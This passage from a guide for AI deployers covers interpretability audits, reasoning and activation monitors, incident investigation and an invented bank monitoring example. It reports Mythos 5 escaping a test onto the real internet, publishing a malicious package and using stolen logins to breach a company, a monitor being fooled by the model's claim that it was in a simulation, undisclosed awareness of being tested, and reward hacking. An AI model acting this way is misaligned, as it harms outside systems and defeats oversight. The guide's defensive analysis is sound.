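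Another finding from the same audit led to something researchers could check directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the tool behind the English descriptions in Anthropic's system cards. One model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for closely matching the original activation, which encourages informative descriptions but doesn't guarantee that they are true.

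An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers followed this lead to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Behavioural testing had revealed the problem, and interpretability helped find a cause that the developer could fix. The researchers work for Anthropic, but their discovery of the bad data doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are reliable in general.

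The audit also found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't write this down. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's similar work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his team's plans. He works for a competitor, so his praise is better evidence of the work's value than Anthropic's own praise.

These audits had gaps despite good tools. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. A deployer can allow for such gaps by launching with a few users and limited permissions, then expanding both as evidence from real use comes in.

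### Setting up monitoring

OpenAI has said the chain-of-thought monitor it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. As Henry notes, the monitor wasn't running on that test. A deployer may gain more by checking that its existing monitor covers every system than by buying a more advanced one.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail when switched on. Anthropic tried several monitors on the transcripts of three incidents. Its new monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case because it also accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated.

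A probe doesn't rely on the model's written argument, which is one reason to monitor internals as well. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models game the measure of success, and probes that can detect it with little enough compute to run all the time. Such probes could add early warnings when the output looks fine. However, Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and this is a research result, not a record of how the probes performed for a customer. The word "know" in the title also claims more than detecting a signal shows. A buyer could ask a customer who has used the probes for six months how many alarms were real.

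The best monitor depends on what examples the deployer has. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text, with no extra training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone did the work in a programme that Anthropic runs, but the result doesn't especially favour the new method. Neurons might still give a reasonable first warning of a kind of misuse the deployer has never seen.

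### Investigating an incident

After an incident, the first job is to establish what the system did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases by action, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Records of the model's actions can establish this, and interpretability becomes relevant when someone asks why the model acted as it did.

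In the most serious of the four break-ins, Mythos 5 was supposed to steal a piece of data from a fictional company. It reached the real internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

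Anthropic tested this explanation by changing what the model saw. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then reran the incident from just before the model committed to the attack. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that a server was on the public internet reliably stopped its planned upload.

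The researchers also looked at the activations. Of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 came with descriptions suggesting that the setting was real. A second tool found words of doubt, such as "perhaps", slightly more active than in a comparison sample. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive by itself and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. Some descriptions, such as "Building a justification for continuing", may simply summarise what the model was writing.

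Interpretability therefore added a little support to a conclusion that rested mainly on behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the separate incident at AISI by studying Mythos 5's behaviour and written reasoning. Both organisations have a stake in the findings, because Anthropic makes the model and AISI (2026) was investigating an incident in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its normal practice, and the model exceeded its instructions in 9 of 43 runs. Both published their analyses, so readers can compare them.

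A deployer can run some of these experiments without seeing activations, by replaying the records up to the mistake, changing one fact and seeing whether the model acts differently. Whether to ask the developer for internal evidence depends on what the deployer still has to decide. Anthropic believes that the four break-ins wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, so nobody had to settle what Mythos 5 believed before isolating the tests. What it believed matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the same model with a different task.

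### Telling customers or a board

In its first account of the break-ins, on 30 July 2026, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation for Mythos 5 the same day. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it had been wrong to describe the model's beliefs so confidently "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

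A board paper from August that said "the model thought it was in a simulation" would now need correcting, while one that said "the model wrote that it was in a simulation" would still be accurate. The safest way to report an incident is to describe what the system did and wrote, then separately give any explanation of its motives and name whoever proposed it. If that explanation later changes, the person who briefed the board should say so at the next meeting.

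Statements to customers need less detail but the same care. "Our assistant can't deceive you" is a promise about every future conversation, and no monitor can support it. "We use software to pick out conversations for our staff to check, and it misses some" is less impressive but true, and it gives customers a reason to keep complaining when something goes wrong.

### A bank and the monitor that "reads intentions"

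Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to answer questions about accounts and fees. The supplier runs the assistant on an open-weight model, so it can see the model's activations, and it offers the bank an extra monitor that "reads the model's intentions with 99% accuracy". This example and its figures are invented.

A bank employee starts by tracing the slogan to a study on the supplier's website. The supplier told its model to mislead customers in 1,000 conversations and to answer honestly in another 1,000. It then trained a probe to tell the two apart, and the probe scored an AUROC of 0.99 on 2,000 new conversations of the same kinds. The study shows that the probe can detect activations that accompany instructed deception, but not that it detects intentions or will recognise an assistant that misleads people without being told to.

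The employee then asks for the missing rates. The supplier recommends a setting that caught 90% of misleading conversations in the test and flagged 2% of honest ones. A stricter setting caught 60% and flagged 0.1%. The bank has 200,000 conversations a month and guesses from complaints that 1 in 2,000 is seriously misleading, which would be 100 a month.

| Expected each month | Recommended setting | Stricter setting |
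|---|---|---|
| Misleading conversations caught | 90 | 60 |
| Honest conversations flagged | about 4,000 | about 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2% | 23% |
| Review time, at five minutes per alarm | 341 hours | 22 hours |

The bank has enough staff to handle the alerts from the stricter setting, but not from the recommended one. However, the 0.1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 1,000 honest conversations. If the true rate is 0.5%, staff will face about 1,000 false alarms a month. The supplier compared its probe with a keyword search, but not with a second AI model that reads the conversation. A second model might be cheaper and work just as well.

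The law doesn't settle the matter. The monitor gives no reasons for refusing a loan, so the bank's duties to applicants stay the same. The bank does have 80 past conversations in which it upheld a customer's complaint that the assistant was misleading. The supplier can run these through the model again and count how many the probe flags. The employee writes this memo:

> To the risk committee, 7 December 2026: We will try the monitor for three months from 4 January, at the stricter setting. Staff will review the alarms, the monitor will not block messages, and we will keep our existing checks. The supplier claims that the monitor "reads the model's intentions with 99% accuracy". In the supplier's test, it was good at separating conversations where the model had orders to mislead from honest ones, but the 99% is not the chance that an alarm is right. We expect about 260 alarms a month, of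 which about 60 will be real. We are 95% confident that the monitor finds more problems than checking conversations at random, 65% confident that it catches at least 30% of misleading conversations, and 40% confident that it finds many problems a cheaper text-reading monitor would miss. We will stop if it flags fewer than 24 of our 80 upheld complaints, or adds almost nothing to a text-reading monitor. We will consider holding flagged messages for approval if at least half of the alarms are real. The head of customer service is responsible for reviewing this decision on 12 April 2027, or as soon as the supplier changes the model.

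The memo assesses the tool separately from its slogan, which makes it harder for a committee member to reject the product just because the slogan is wrong. If staff spent the same 22 hours a month checking 260 randomly chosen conversations, they would find a seriously misleading one about every eight months. With the monitor, they would find 60 a month by the supplier's figures, and ten a month even if it caught only a tenth of the misleading conversations.

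Random checking is easy to beat, so the memo also compares the supplier's probe with a text-reading monitor. Suppose that by April the text-reading monitor has flagged 44 of the 80 complaints and the probe only 35. If the text-reading monitor missed 13 of those 35, using both would catch 57, and the committee has to decide whether the extra 13 are worth the price. The memo records that the employee gave the probe only a 40% chance of finding many problems that the other monitor would miss, so the committee can see that the result was better than expected and that nobody adjusted the forecast afterwards.
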